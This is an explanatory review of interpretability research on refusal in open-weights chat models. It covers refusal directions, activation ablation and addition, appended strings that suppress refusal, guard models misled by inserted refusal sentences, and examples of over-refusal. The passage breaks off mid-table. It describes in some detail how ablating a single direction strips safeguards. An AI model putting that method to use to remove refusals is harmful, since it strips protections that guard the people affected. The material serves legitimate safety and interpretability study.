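# Testing how open-weights language models refuse, using quick reversible interventions

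## Refusal training and the interventions used to study it

A language model refuses when it declines a request, usually with a short apology and sometimes with an offer of other help. Developers train chat models to refuse requests whose answers could do harm. After this training, most chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests, but the training doesn't show how the network arrives at a refusal. Since about 2023, researchers have investigated this through interventions, in which they change something inside a model while it runs, count how often it refuses, and then undo the change.

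Such experiments need access to the model's internals. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weights model, whereas users of a closed model see only the input and output text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), open weights help research, but they also make it easier for people with bad intentions to remove safeguards, and developers cannot recall weights they have released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore includes deliberate tampering among the tests that a risk assessment of an open model needs.

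Most open-weights releases include only the finished parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) also published the training data and the intermediate versions of their models, which makes Olmo 3 a convenient example of how training produces refusal.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training for chat starts from a base model, a network that has learned to continue text of all kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show it requests paired with sample replies and adjust the weights to make those replies more probable. To teach refusal they include harmful requests whose sample replies are refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the objective as a weighted sum:

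L = α · (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) · (loss on answers to benign requests)

The loss on a reply is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, so a smaller loss means a more probable reply. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the refusals count. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports, based on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, that a model trained on a dataset with only about 5% refusals often replies safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

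The second term is needed because a model trained only on harmful requests could lower its loss by refusing everything. The safety examples in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) pair short task requests almost only with refusals, so its training mix adds general instruction data. Even with a good mix, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a stalled computer program because the wording resembles a violent request. Researchers call this over-refusal, or exaggerated safety, and *RISA* (2026) links it to an excess of safety examples. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) includes an explicit constraint against refusing safe prompts in its training objective.

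After training the chat model on examples, developers usually train it on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to predict which replies people rank higher, then adjust the chat model towards replies that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works without the second model. It compares two replies to the same request and adjusts the chat model's weights to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the other. The preferred reply is a refusal if the request is harmful and an answer if it is benign.

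*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million examples in the supervised stage and 150,000 preference pairs after it. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

Training has a large effect on refusal, but not every stage strengthens it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models across training stages. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests a model should decline, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.0% in the ordinary chat version. DPO then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning brought it partway back down, to 3.9%. The reinforcement learning prompts covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, but had no safety category. Training aimed at something else can therefore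 strengthen or weaken refusal.

### Why the weights do not show it

The loss in these objectives depends only on output probabilities, and a network with seven billion weights has an enormous number of settings that produce much the same replies. The weights are not labeled by function, and the model uses the same matrices to produce a refusal as it does to produce a recipe or a poem. Comparing the downloaded weights with those of the base model shows that many have shifted slightly, but it does not explain what the shifts do together.

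Two models that refuse the same requests may compute the refusal differently, and telling the mechanisms apart requires an experiment on the running network. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three models to refuse and found that the training method, as well as the data, affected how the models computed refusal.

### One request, from tokens to the first word of the reply

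Suppose a user types "Write a threatening letter to my neighbour". The software cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then wraps them in the chat template, a set of special tokens, the same for every request, that mark where the user's message ends and where the model's reply begins.

Each token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of (typically) a few thousand numbers that the model looks up in a table. From there on, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. A model has some dozens of layers, and each layer adds to the residual stream twice. With x for the vector at one position:

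x̃ = x + Attention(x at this position and all earlier ones)
next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately. Both add to the vector rather than replace it, so what an early layer writes can remain available to a much later one.

The template tokens after the user's message occupy the positions that matter most for refusal. Since these tokens never vary, any difference between their activations for two requests must have come from the requests, through attention. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it runs, as opposed to its weights, which stay fixed. At the last template token, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The most probable token becomes the first token of the reply.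 The model then appends it to the input and repeats the process to produce the next one.

The first word of a response does much to determine whether the model refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) averaged the first-word probabilities of a small model from Google's Gemma family over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The most likely first word was "I" by far for harmful instructions, as in "I cannot", and "Sure" for harmless ones. The network has therefore separated the two kinds of request somewhere between the embedding and the final vector used to predict that word.

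### Directions, and two things to do with them

A direction is a vector of length one in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept or behaviour. The simplest way to estimate one is the difference in means. Researchers average the model's activations at a chosen place over a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract the second average from the first.

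Suppose that activations have only two dimensions. Two harmful requests give the activations (5, 5) and (5, 3), which average (5, 4), and two harmless ones give (3, −1) and (1, 1), which average (2, 0). The difference in means is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product x·r measures how strongly an activation x expresses this direction. For (5, 5) it is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, and for (3, −1) it is 1.

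Activation addition replaces x with x + a·r, where the number a scales r. Ablation replaces x with x − (x·r)r, which removes the part of x that lies along r.

| Request | x | x·r | After adding 5r | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (5, 5) | 7 | (8, 9) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Harmless | (3, −1) | 1 | (6, 3) | (2.4, −1.8) |

After the push, the harmless request has a component of 6 along r, close to the harmful average of 6.2. If later layers use that component, the model should now refuse the request. Ablation sets the component to zero for both requests, so later layers can no longer use it to distinguish them. Ablation leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged, so the two ablated vectors still differ in length, with (2.4, −1.8) three times as long as (0.8, −0.6).

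Addition shifts the activations by the same amount for every input, whereas ablation removes whatever component along r is present, which is seven units for one request and one for the other. After a single ablation, the next layer may add a component along r again, so experimenters who want it gone throughout have to keep removing it as the computation proceeds.

A direction counts as a refusal direction if adding it to the activations makes the model refuse more often and ablating it makes the model refuse less often. The difference in means between activations for harmful and harmless prompts is only a candidate, because the two sets of prompts may also differ in topic, tone or sentence length.

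### What each intervention touches, and what it costs

The changes described so far act on activations. They exist only while the model runs, and the file of weights stays as it was.

Other interventions act earlier, changing the input and leaving the network unmodified. An experimenter can append tokens to the request and see whether the model still refuses, or alter the embeddings directly, which allows vectors that correspond to no word. Both show how the network processes unusual inputs. Arditi and colleagues used appended tokens this way, comparing a specially constructed string with random strings of the same length to see which weakened the signal along their refusal direction.

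A weight edit changes the model's parameters by a formula, without training. Ablation can be written exactly as a weight edit. If a matrix W takes some internal vector z and adds Wz to the residual stream, then the edited matrix W − r(rᵀW) adds Wz minus its component along r. A layer that would have written (5, 5) in the example above writes (0.8, −0.6). Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) work through this equivalence in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* and point out that activation addition has no such counterpart. It adds a constant vector, which does not scale with z, so no change to W can reproduce it. A weight edit persists in the file until someone restores the original weights. Confirming that any of these kinds of change is gone requires separate tests.

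All of these interventions take little compute compared with training. Arditi and colleagues needed about an hour to pick one direction from many candidates for models of 72 billion parameters, the largest they studied. A modest safety fine-tuning run in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) took roughly 20 GPU-hours, including evaluation, even though it trained only a small set of added weights. Glass and colleagues used four high-end GPUs and 262,144 examples to retrain every weight of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues ran the supervised stage for their 32-billion-parameter model at four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of nearly 37,000 GPU-hours.

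The last figure covers everything the model learned in that stage, and refusal was a small part of it, so the ratio overstates the interventions' advantage. Still, each intervention takes an hour or less, so a researcher can try hundreds of directions, including useless ones for comparison, on a model that is otherwise identical each time. Two fine-tuning runs produce two different networks, and any comparison between them mixes the change under study with every other difference between them.

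### Averages or gradient descent

A refusal direction can be found without fine-tuning in two rather different ways. The difference in means needs only forward passes and some arithmetic. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for a direction by gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train networks. They froze all the weights and adjusted only the vector. Their loss favours vectors that cause refusals of harmless requests when added and prevent refusals of harmful ones when ablated. A third term penalises a vector if ablating it changes the replies to harmless requests.

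Training a vector this way is still optimisation, but it adjusts a few thousand numbers instead of several billion and leaves the model unchanged. If an average computed without regard to its effects turns out to control refusal, the result is mildly surprising and therefore informative. A vector trained by gradient descent to control refusal will quite possibly do so even if the network makes little use of it in ordinary operation. The distinction between the two methods is not perfectly sharp, because Arditi and colleagues also selected by effect. They computed an average for each combination of layer and template position and kept the one that worked best on a validation set, though they chose from a far smaller pool than gradient descent searches.

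### Scoring a refusal

Every result in this field is a difference between two refusal rates, and measuring those rates requires deciding which replies are refusals. The oldest method is phrase matching, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of a list of stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It is fast and exactly repeatable.

Phrase matching can misclassify replies in both directions. A reply may open with a warning and then answer in full, and the matcher will count it as a refusal. The list that Glass and colleagues used for comparison even contains the words "illegal" and "harmful", which a helpful answer about the law might include. A reply can also avoid every stock phrase and still not help. It may change the subject, promise an answer that never comes, or consist of nonsense. Nonsense is a particular danger here, because an intervention that is too strong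 garbles the model's output. Garbled text contains no apologies, so the matcher counts it as compliance.

Arditi and colleagues therefore scored refusal by phrase matching and scored safety separately, using a second language model to judge whether each reply contained harmful content. A nonsensical reply then counts as neither a refusal nor harmful. Other studies ask the judge directly whether the reply is a refusal. Glass and colleagues did this, instructing the judge to count a warning followed by an answer as compliance and a pretended answer as refusal. Across 3,000 replies, their judge agreed with phrase matching 92.4% of the time and found somewhat fewer refusals (58.6% against 63.1%). Most of the disagreements were over warnings followed by answers. The researchers read about a fifth of the disputed cases and agreed with the judge in every case they read.

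However, judges can mistake a harmful reply for a harmless one when it contains a refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested nine guard models, which are classifiers trained to flag harmful text. They inserted a sentence of refusal into replies labelled harmful in their datasets and left the rest of each reply unchanged. For the worst-affected guard, at least one of three such sentences, placed at the start of the reply, changed the verdict from "harmful" to "harmless" in 37.7% of cases. Neutral sentences did this in 0.7%. The likely cause is the guard's training data, in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "harmless". Two guards trained on more varied safe replies were barely affected.

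This matters for intervention experiments because a half-suppressed refusal may well produce a reply that apologises and then complies. A phrase matcher and a susceptible guard would both count such a reply as a refusal and so understate the intervention's effect. Their agreement therefore doesn't confirm that the label is correct.

To compare refusal quickly without generating replies, Arditi and colleagues summed the probability P of the few tokens that a given model tends to use to begin refusals, and took the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). A value above zero means that the model is more likely than not to begin with one of these tokens. The measure's accuracy depends on how well the first token predicts a refusal, since a harmless answer can also begin with "I".

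A model's refusal rate on harmful requests is hard to interpret without its rate on harmless ones, because an intervention that makes the model refuse everything scores perfectly on harmful requests but makes the model useless. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore reports refusal, over-refusal and accuracy together. Researchers usually measure over-refusal on benchmarks of safe requests that look dangerous, such as the commonly used XSTest.

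### Necessary and sufficient

Ablation tests whether a direction is necessary for refusal, meaning that the model stops refusing harmful requests once the direction is removed. Addition tests whether the direction is sufficient, meaning that adding it alone makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction was both necessary and sufficient in each of thirteen chat models.

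A direction can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary. If a network has two independent routes to refusal, each with its own direction, then adding either direction produces refusals, so each is sufficient. Ablating either one does not stop refusals, because the other route still works, so neither is necessary. A direction could also be necessary without being sufficient, if it carries a signal that refusal requires but that cannot trigger refusal alone.

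Experiments that test whether a direction is necessary or sufficient for refusal measure only how often a model refuses, on one set of prompts and with one scoring method. Sufficiency also depends on how much of the direction is added, since a large enough addition may drive the activations to values that no real request would produce. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes a more cautious claim, using addition and ablation to test the "representational relevance" of its directions "rather than to establish causal mediation".

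It is also possible that any disturbance of that size would have lowered the refusal rate. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of how models refuse politically sensitive questions, checks for this in five models by comparing the effect of ablating the political direction with the effects of ablating a sentiment direction, a formality direction and a random direction. If ablating the random direction lowers refusal as much as ablating the political one, then the political direction was not necessary in any useful sense, and the experiment has measured only how easily the model's behavior is disrupted.

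## One direction that changes refusal in thirteen chat models

Much of the current work on refusal directions builds on a study that Arditi and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They had first tried to trace refusal to individual attention heads and neurons, which gave them the rough outline of a circuit but little insight. They then turned to the coarser hypothesis that all harmful requests, whatever their subject, produce a common signal partway through the network that leads to refusal.

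If there is such a bottleneck, removing the signal should stop the model from refusing harmful requests of every kind, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Earlier work had already shown a weaker form of the second effect. In 2023 Zou and colleagues made models refuse more by strengthening a direction for harmfulness. Panickssery and colleagues used a vector to steer a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about refusing, but it had little effect on the model's longer replies. Arditi's team claimed to have the first intervention that consistently stopped refusals while leaving the model coherent.

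### The models, the prompts and the choice of a direction

The thirteen models have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and belong to five families: Qwen (four models), Llama-2 (three), and Yi, Gemma and Llama-3 (two each). For safety training, the Qwen and Yi developers fine-tuned on examples, while the Gemma and Llama developers used preference optimisation, so a result that holds in all thirteen models doesn't depend on one training method. But models in the same family share much of their data and training, so the study is closer to five independent tests than to thirteen.

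For each model, Arditi and colleagues estimated candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then chose among them using another 32 of each for validation. None of these requests appeared in the final tests. For validation, they kept only harmful requests the model was inclined to refuse and harmless ones it was inclined to answer, judged by the log-odds of a refusal's first token.

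The team tested every candidate direction in three ways. They ablated it and recorded the refusal log-odds on harmful requests, which should be low. They added it and recorded the log-odds on harmless requests, which had to be above zero. They also checked that ablating it barely changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests. They excluded candidates from the final layers, where a direction may stand for a particular output word. Removing such a direction could stop a model from writing the "I" of "I cannot", which would lower the refusal rate but leave the mechanism that leads to refusal intact.

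The tests used 100 new harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, harassment and privacy, and 100 new harmless ones. The models always produced the most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause differences between replies with and without the intervention. The team scored refusal by phrase matching and safety with a classifier from Meta.

### Ablation and addition

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Ablating the direction throughout the network lowered refusal rates and made unsafe replies common. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share the classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. With 100 requests, the standard error of a rate is at most five percentage points, so sampling noise cannot explain these changes.

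The two scores differ after ablation because some replies contained neither a refusal nor anything harmful. When the team asked the edited Llama-3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it offered to help and then explained that no such evidence exists.

After ablation, Llama-3 8B still repeated one of its standard refusal sentences when the researchers asked it to, but it no longer used those words in response to a harmful request. Ablation therefore did more than block certain words.

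To test the other half of the hypothesis, the team added the whole difference-in-means vector to the activations at a single layer, which moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. (In the worked example above, this means adding 5r.) Models then refused harmless requests that they normally answered. When asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B said it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also declined to list some verbs in the present continuous, saying this would be illegal and unethical.

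### Why the authors called the direction necessary and sufficient

The ablation test showed that the direction is necessary for refusal, and the addition test showed that it is sufficient. The claim follows from these two results. The paper's title sums them up with the word "mediated", which means that a harmful request affects the reply through the direction.

The selection procedure partly guaranteed the sufficiency result. It excluded any candidate that failed to raise refusal on the validation requests, so the chosen direction was bound to look sufficient on those requests. But the procedure did not guarantee that the direction would work on new requests, or that every model would have an eligible candidate. The real finding is that all thirteen models had one. Arditi and colleagues describe the work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find such a direction.

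The margins vary widely between models. On the validation requests, adding the chosen direction gave Llama-3 8B average refusal log-odds of 7.7, equivalent to a probability above 99.9% that the reply begins like a refusal. For Llama-3 70B, they were 0.126, or about 53%. Both directions passed the threshold, but the evidence that adding the direction is enough to cause refusal is much weaker for the larger model.

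Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, added a random-direction control to a small reproduction on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered refusal of harmful requests that had not been used to find it, but ablating a random direction of the same size did not. Adding the difference-in-means direction raised refusal of harmless requests, as in the original study. The reproduction covers only one model because the one Leung started with could not be tested.

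An experiment by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the direction also matters when nobody edits the activations. They appended a string, made without reference to the direction, that usually stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing. Across 128 harmful requests, the string lowered the component along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the appended tokens. They tested only one string on one small model.

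These results don't rule out other directions that control refusal, and later studies found several that each do so within a single model.

### What else changes when the direction is gone

We could learn little about refusal in particular from an edit that ruined a model's general abilities. The ablation can also be written into the weights, and Arditi and colleagues compared models edited this way with the originals on several standard benchmarks. Averaged over the thirteen models, the scores changed as follows, in percentage points.

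| Benchmark | Content | Average change | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 |
| ARC | School science questions | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 |
| GSM8K | Word problems in arithmetic | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 |

Most of the changes on the first three benchmarks are too small to distinguish from noise. The main exception is Qwen 7B, which loses 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K.

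TruthfulQA is different because all thirteen models did worse. Within each family, larger models lost less. The four Qwen models, from smallest to largest, dropped by 4.6, 3.7, 2.5 and 1.4 points. A larger network may use its extra dimensions to keep apart signals that a smaller one has to combine, but benchmark scores alone cannot establish that.

Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. One of its questions is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B corrected the premise. The edited version acknowledged that there was no definitive proof but suggested reasons governments might hide the truth.

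A model that corrects a false premise or declines a harmful request is, in both cases, not going along with the user. The direction may therefore carry a broader signal for resisting the user's framing, with refusal as its most visible effect. Alternatively, truthfulness may have a separate signal that happens to point partly the same way, in which case ablating the direction would also remove the part that overlaps.

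The first explanation has some independent support. Arditi and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues, who had earlier removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, also saw TruthfulQA scores fall. Fine-tuning does not delete a chosen direction, so an accident of geometry is a less natural explanation for that drop. But training a model on harmful replies could make it less truthful for reasons unrelated to refusal. Under either explanation, the vector that the study calls a refusal direction affects some behaviour other than refusal.

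Ablating the direction gives a cleaner measurement than subtracting the difference in means, because it changes less of the model's other behavior. The researchers compared the two by measuring the model's loss on its own normal replies to harmless requests. In Llama-3 8B, this loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction. Harmless requests have only a small component along the direction, so ablation hardly moves them, while subtraction pushes them into a region that ordinary requests do not reach.

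### Safe behaviour that survives ablation

The chat templates in the main experiments contained no system prompt, the text a developer can place before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. Arditi and colleagues also ran a second benchmark of 159 harmful requests, whose rules required each model's default system prompt. Llama-2's default prompt tells the model at some length to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant.

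With the direction ablated, Llama-2 7B gave harmful replies to 23% of the requests with its default prompt and 80% without it. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 4% and 63%. Qwen 7B gave harmful replies to between 75% and 79% of the requests with or without its default prompt.

The edit removed the ablated direction's component everywhere, so something else must have held the Llama-2 models back. This suggests a second route to safe behaviour, in which the model follows an instruction to avoid harm much as it would follow an instruction to answer in French. For Llama-2, then, the direction was necessary for most refusals when the prompt did not ask for caution, but much less so when it did.

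Prompt wording explains only part of the difference between the families. When the team gave Llama-2's prompt to two edited Qwen models, the share of harmful replies fell only from 79% to 76% in one and from 84% to 78% in the other. They then ran Llama-2 7B and Qwen 7B under twelve system-prompt settings. Llama-2 averaged 30% harmful replies with a standard deviation of 23 points, while Qwen averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 6. Llama-2 appears to respond more strongly to system-level instructions in general, probably because of how Meta trained it, and a model without that training gets little protection from the same prompt.

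The benchmark counts harmful replies, so it doesn't show how the Llama-2 models avoided giving them. The models may have refused through a second internal mechanism, or they may have answered harmlessly without refusing, which phrase matching would miss.

### Was it a success for interpretability?

The team posted a preview in April 2024 on an online forum for alignment researchers, where commenters discussed the value of the result. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, described it as primarily interpretability work and not directly safety work. The aim was to test whether knowledge of a model's internals could achieve anything on a real task, as a check on the methods and the theory behind them. Another researcher agreed, and said such checks are needed because it is easy in this field to misread the evidence and believe you have discovered something profound.

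One commenter argued that fine-tuning could already remove a model's refusals, so the new method was no improvement and its success gave no reason to put more confidence in the theory. He also doubted that anyone looking for the most effective way to remove refusals would end up with this technique.

The defence was based on how the team had chosen its subject. A large network contains so many signals that a researcher free to pick any of them will always find one that looks neat, such as a feature for Arabic text. This is known as the streetlight effect. Refusal is one of a fairly short list of behaviours that people already cared about for practical reasons, so a tidy result there is harder to attribute to cherry-picking. The sceptic accepted the point and said it made the results slightly better.

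Nanda conceded that the method was no qualitative improvement on fine-tuning and that even whether it was cheaper needed proper benchmarking. He still counted it as a partial victory, because a new technique only slightly worse than fine-tuning was more than most earlier interpretability work had achieved. He later pointed out that others had published more than 2,000 models edited with a variant of the method, and took this as evidence that it beat the alternatives on some measure.

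The sceptic has a good case on performance alone, because fine-tuning reduced refusals at least as much as ablation did in the paper's comparison on Llama-3 8B. The method's popularity shows that people found it convenient, but this is little evidence that its account of refusal is correct. Better evidence is that removing a single vector, computed by simple averaging, reduces refusals and adding it causes them. The bottleneck hypothesis predicts both effects, whereas the success of fine-tuning gives no reason to expect them.

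However, another version of the worry about easy cases is that most concepts may correspond to a single direction. Looking back on the paper, Nanda wrote that he had already considered this standard wisdom and had not expected the result to attract so much attention. If he was right about most concepts, finding a direction for refusal shows that refusal resembles other things a network represents, but it tells us less about what refusal training in particular does to a model.

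### What the direction might stand for

Arditi and colleagues call the vector a "refusal direction" because of what it does. They say it could instead represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. Their procedure cannot distinguish these possibilities because it compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so an average over these requests reflects both harm and refusal.

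Some of their other results suggest that the direction represents harm rather than refusal. They ran four base models, which have had no refusal training, on harmful and harmless requests and compared the activations with the direction taken from each corresponding chat model. The match was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. Base models do not refuse harmful requests, so the direction can hardly be a signal to refuse in those models. This suggests that refusal training linked refusal to a representation the network had already learned from ordinary text.

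The replies about yoga and verbs also fit this reading, since Gemma described the topics as dangerous or unethical when it declined. But they are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Gemma's training may have paired refusals with warnings of harm. If so, a model pushed into starting a refusal would continue with a warning, whatever the direction represented.

One exchange, however, suggests that the direction is not the network's only representation of harm. The team gave the edited Llama-3 8B a list of five requests and asked which it would accept. It accepted the two harmless ones and rejected the three that the original model had also rejected, although its reasons made little sense. It could evidently still distinguish harmful from harmless requests without the direction. A single example cannot settle the matter, and separating harm from refusal requires testing harmful requests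 that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

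## Judging a request harmful and refusing it are separate steps

The refusal direction described in the previous section could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate them in the chat models Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They argue that these models represent harmfulness at the end of the user's request and refusal slightly later, at the end of the chat template, and that each has its own direction.

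### Refusal without the closing template tokens

Zhao and colleagues left out the template tokens that follow the request, so the model's reply started right after the request's last word. They used phrase matching to count refusals of harmful requests.

| Model | Refusal rate with closing tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
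| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The weights were the same in both conditions, so the missing tokens must account for the drop. The researchers hypothesize that the network has already detected the harm by the last word of the request but forms the refusal only as it processes the template tokens.

The figures support a weak version of this at most. Without the closing tokens, the models still refused between 59% and 85% of the requests, so they can evidently form a refusal without them. The tokens also give the network extra positions at which to compute and signal that the assistant's reply is starting. Without that signal, a model may carry on writing text, which a phrase matcher counts as compliance. In one published example that fits this pattern, Llama-2 was given a request for a tutorial on manipulating people without the closing tokens, and it began a chatty article about magic tricks.

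Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, had already tested a similar idea with all the tokens in place. Under this idea, which they call template-anchored safety alignment, a model starting its reply relies mainly on information gathered at the closing template tokens and takes little directly from the request. They studied six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests of equal token length.

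The researchers first measured attention at the last template token, where each attention head distributes its weight over the positions in the input. For every head, they totaled the weight on the request and on the closing template separately, then subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Harmful requests shifted weight from the request to the template. In one head of Llama-3 8B, the focus moved from the noun "tea" in the request to the word "assistant" in the template.

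Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but that information may not affect the reply. Leong and colleagues therefore used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. They ran the model on a harmful request, but replaced the values the last token received from either the request positions or the template positions with values from a harmless request. They then scored how far the final activation pointed from the average for harmful requests towards the average for harmless ones. Replacing values at the template positions in a few important heads raised the score substantially. The same change at the request positions had little effect, and in most models a large gap remained even when they changed many heads.

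This is better evidence than deleting the tokens, because the model still receives a normal input. It shows that the template tokens have collected important information from the request before the last token attends to them. That information could be a judgment that the request is harmful or a decision to refuse it. The score cannot distinguish the two, because it compares harmful requests, which these models refuse, with harmless ones, which they answer.

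A later study tested the template's role through distillation, which trains a small student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled students on ordinary instruction data, formatted either with the chat template or as plain text, and then tested all of them with the template. If refusal depends on what the network computes at the template tokens, training with those tokens present should weaken refusal more. In Gemma-2 2B, compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0% to 51.4% after training with the template, but only to 19.2% after training on plain text. Training with the template also shifted the student's refusal direction further from its original position than training on plain text did.

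The researchers conclude that the student's format matters most, but their figures make this doubtful. Gemma's compliance was only 18.3% when the student used the template and the teacher did not, and the large loss appeared only when both used it. A simple anchoring account would predict damage whenever the student trained with the template, so the experiment partly supports that account.

### The cases that can tell harm from refusal

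Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token of the template to find out what each position represents. Both positions can attend to the whole request.

At each layer and position they computed two averages, or cluster centres. One, H, came from harmful requests that the model refused, and the other, B, from harmless requests that it accepted. For any other request with activation h, they calculated

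s = cos(h, H) − cos(h, B)

where cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A positive s places the request with the refused harmful ones, a negative s with the accepted harmless ones.

Most requests are useless for this test because the model refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones. The table shows which centre each kind of request should be closer to under each of the two hypotheses.

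| Kind of request | If the position represents harm | If it represents refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | H | H |
| Harmless, accepted | B | B |
| Harmful, accepted | H | B |
| Harmless, refused | B | H |

The researchers could therefore test the hypotheses against each other only on a model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused. The three models refused nearly everything in the plainer sets of harmful requests, so the researchers used SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories, to find enough harmful requests that the models accepted. The harmless requests that the models refused came from XSTest. Llama-3, for instance, declined to explain how to "strangle options" to make money, although a strangle is an options trading strategy.

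At the last request token, the mistakes matched the harm column in all three models and across most layers. Harmful requests lay near H even when the model accepted them. At the last template token, the mistakes matched the refusal column instead, in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2. The researchers also tested neighbouring positions, but both kinds of mistake matched the harm column in every model only at the last request token.

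Averaging s over the layers gives each request a harmfulness score at the first position and a refusal score at the second. In Llama-2, the two scores rose and fell together for ordinary requests. Harmless requests that the model refused had clearly low harmfulness scores, while many harmful requests it accepted had positive scores. A word such as "strangle" can apparently trigger a refusal even when the model represents the request as harmless.

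One weakness is that the researchers computed the harmless centre partly from XSTest requests that the models had answered. The refused XSTest requests may lie near that centre because they share both its phrasing and its harmlessness. Even a perfect separation would not show whether later layers use the difference, so testing that requires an intervention.

### Why refusal rates are not enough

Zhao and colleagues used the difference in means at the last request token as their harmfulness direction and the difference at the last template token as their refusal direction. They computed the refusal direction much as Arditi and colleagues had. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse. In Llama-3, the refusal rate was 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much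 less effective than the refusal direction.

The two vectors nevertheless point in different directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2. For comparison, the average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.57 for activations of requests that the model refused and −0.14 for those of requests it accepted.

The refusal rates cannot show what either vector means, because a vector that makes the model judge a request harmful would lead to a refusal, and so would one that triggers refusal directly. To tell these apart, the researchers needed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce opposite words.

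### The reply inversion task

In this task the model answers a question about a request instead of carrying it out. The researchers write the request into the prompt as something the user wants to do, then ask whether the prompt could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without any intervention, it should answer "No" when the request is harmless, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and "Certainly" when it is harmful.

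Here, a harmful request leads to an affirmative reply instead of the usual negative one. If a direction represents harm, adding it to the harmless request should therefore change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding a direction that represents refusal should, if anything, make "No" more likely.

The researchers then added each direction to harmless requests and subtracted it from harmful ones. Qwen2's answers changed as follows, and the other models gave similar results.

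| Request | Intervention | Normal answer | Answer after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | No | Moves towards "Certainly" |
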